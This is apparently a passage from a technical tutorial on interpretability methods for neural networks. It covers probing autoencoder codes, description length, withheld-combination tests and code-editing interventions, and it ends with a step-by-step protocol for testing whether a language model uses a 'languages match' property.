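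When a probe is trained on an autoencoder's code, description length counts the work of the probe but not that of the encoder. In the adding network, a code unit equal to $ab$ would let a linear probe learn the product from very few labels. The researcher should also train a nonlinear probe on the raw activations and measure its description length. The difference shows how much the encoder helped. Even a short description length on the raw activations does not prove that the network computed the property, since a probe can easily learn the XOR of two clearly stored facts.

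A graph of accuracy against probe size shows more than a single number. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) recommends comparing whole curves, because either extreme of probe size gives absurd results. With the simplest probes, an encoding that merely assigns one unit to each word beats the language model BERT at part-of-speech tagging. With unlimited probes, accuracy depends only on the information in the sentence itself. The paper also shows that description length depends on assumptions about which probes count as simple, and that harder tasks reveal larger differences between representations. BERT's advantage over simple word vectors was much clearer when the probe had to work out a sentence's whole grammatical structure.

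Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, varied the size of MLP probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of cities from two language models' activations. The error fell sharply as they widened the hidden layers, then levelled off. The MLPs were more accurate than linear probes, especially for GPT-Neo. An early plateau suggests that the probe has little computation left to do, though it could still be computing a simple combination such as XOR.

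### Withheld combinations

A researcher can test whether a reader computes a combination itself by withholding some of the examples it would need to learn the rule. For XOR, the researcher trains the reader on (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and tests it on (1, 1). The training labels are 0, 1 and 1, which also fit the rule "$a$ or $b$", so they don't favor XOR for a reader with access only to $a$ and $b$. If the layer already stores the XOR along its own direction, a reader that uses this direction will classify (1, 1) correctly.

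Passing this test is more informative than failing it, because a probe can fail even when the layer stores the XOR. Suppose the layer has one unit for $a$, one for $b$ and a third that equals $s$ times their XOR. The linear probe that separates the three training cases by the widest margin gives equal weight $u = 2/(1 + 2s^2)$ to $a$ and $b$. Its score for the withheld case, (1, 1), is $2u - 1$, which is negative, as it should be, only if $s > \sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$. At $s = 1$ the layer stores the XOR as strongly as $a$ and $b$, but the probe still gets the withheld case wrong.

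A reader can also pass by luck. A reader that computes a single squared sum can fit the three training cases perfectly with either $(a + b)^2$ or $(a - b)^2$. Only the second gives the right answer for (1, 1), and the random starting weights may determine which one the reader learns. Repeating the test with many starting weights and several pairs of facts reduces this risk.

The autoencoder's unlabelled training data should also exclude the withheld combination. Otherwise, the encoder may already have a unit that combines the two facts correctly. This precaution is impossible for a natural language autoencoder, because its language model's original training included such combinations.

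### Changing the code

None of these tests shows that the network uses the property. To test this, the researcher encodes an activation as $z = E(h)$ and changes the part of the code that tracks the property to get $z'$. The researcher then decodes $z'$, inserts the result into the network, and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

Inserting $D(z')$ directly makes two changes at once, the intended edit and the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The error alone can disturb the output considerably. The usual remedy is to add the original error back:

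$$h' = D(z') + \big(h - D(z)\big) = h + D(z') - D(z).$$

If the code does not change, neither does the activation. The natural language autoencoder experiment used a scaled version of this difference to edit the rhyme.

Adding back the error has drawbacks. If the code captures only part of the property, the rest is in the error, so the edited activation contains both the old value and the new one. The network may then use the old value, making the edit appear to fail. If the decoder is curved, the error may also point in the wrong direction at the new position. Suppose an autoencoder encodes each activation as an angle and decodes it to a point on the unit circle. For the activation (1.1, 0), the reconstruction is (1, 0) and the error is (0.1, 0). If the edit changes the angle by 180°, the decoder gives (−1, 0), and adding the error gives (−0.9, 0). The distance from the centre has dropped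 from 1.1 to 0.9, although the edit was meant to change only the angle.

An edited code may also produce an activation that no real input would. In an autoencoder with one unit for each coloured shape, switching on "red circle" without switching off "blue square" gives an activation that represents an object with two colours and two shapes. The network's response to such an activation may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Copying code values from another real input helps avoid this problem, as does checking that the edited activation is about as close to real activations as they are to one another. Random edits of the same size show how much of the effect would come from any disturbance that large.

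Even when the activation is realistic, the output can change because of something other than the property being tested. In the adding network, moving from (1, 5) to (1, 9) raises the product from 5 to 9 and the output from 6 to 10, so a researcher may conclude that the network uses the product. Moving from (1, 5) to (3, 3) raises the product by the same amount, but the output stays at 6. A good intervention therefore changes the property while keeping fixed anything else the network might use.

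Chen and colleagues used the gradients of their probes to shift the activations for city names. Shifting them towards a city's true location made the models better at predicting its country, and making the location less precise made them worse. This shows that later layers respond to the shifts. The improvement is weaker evidence that the models normally rely on the same information, because the researchers supplied the correct location.

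A successful intervention is weaker evidence when the map between activations and codes is flexible, because nonlinear maps trained to match an algorithm can succeed even on untrained networks. Choosing code units by their effect on the output creates a milder form of the same problem. In Korznikov and colleagues' causal-editing test, a trained mask selects which code values to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak there. SAEs with random decoders scored 0.57 to 0.62, so selecting from a large set of random directions was enough for partial success. It is safer to train the autoencoder on reconstruction alone, choose the code units using labels, and fix both before looking at any outputs.

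### A protocol for one property

Suppose a language model scores answers to questions, and a researcher suspects that it gives lower scores when an answer is in a different language from the question. All the texts are in English or French. Let $q$ be 1 for a French question and $r$ be 1 for a French answer. The property, "the languages match", is then $1 - (q \oplus r)$. The researcher records activations from a middle layer at the last token of the answer and proceeds as follows:

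1. Collect equal numbers of texts for all four combinations of languages, with similar topics and lengths. Set some aside for testing, and train several autoencoders on unlabelled activations.
2. Fit a linear probe and an MLP to the raw activations. If either beats chance on new texts, and falls to chance when the researcher shuffles the training labels, the match is *present*. This is a low bar, because the text itself reveals both languages.
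3. Fit a linear probe to each frozen code. If it succeeds, the match is *accessible* to a linear probe on the code. If the linear probe in step 2 failed, the encoder has made the match easier to read.
4. Repeat step 3 with a random encoder, and with arbitrary combinations such as "the question is in French" XOR "the answer mentions food". Similar scores would suggest that the reader combines separate facts by itself.
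5. Repeat step 3 on the word vectors, earlier layers and an untrained copy of the model, and compare description lengths as well as accuracy. A clear advantage for the chosen layer suggests that the model's own processing made the match more accessible.
6. Train new autoencoders and probes without any French answers to French questions, then test them on those texts. Consistent success is evidence that the layer stores the match itself, beyond the two languages.
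7. Start from a matching pair and edit the code to flip $q$, then $r$, then both. If the model's score depends on the match, either flip alone should lower it and both together should leave it about the same. If the model merely prefers English answers, flipping $q$ will have no effect. The predicted pattern supports the claim that the model *uses* the match somewhere, but later layers might compute it from $q$ and $r$.
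8. Change only the part of the code that tracks the match, and confirm that linear probes for $q$ and $r$ give the same readings as before. If the score falls, and random edits of the same size do not lower it, this supports the claim that the model uses this layer's own encoding of the match. The evidence is limited because no real text produces such an activation.

If steps 3 and 7 succeed but steps 4, 6 and 8 do not favour the network, the most likely explanation is that the layer stores the two languages separately, the model compares them in later layers, and the reader has made the same comparison on its own.
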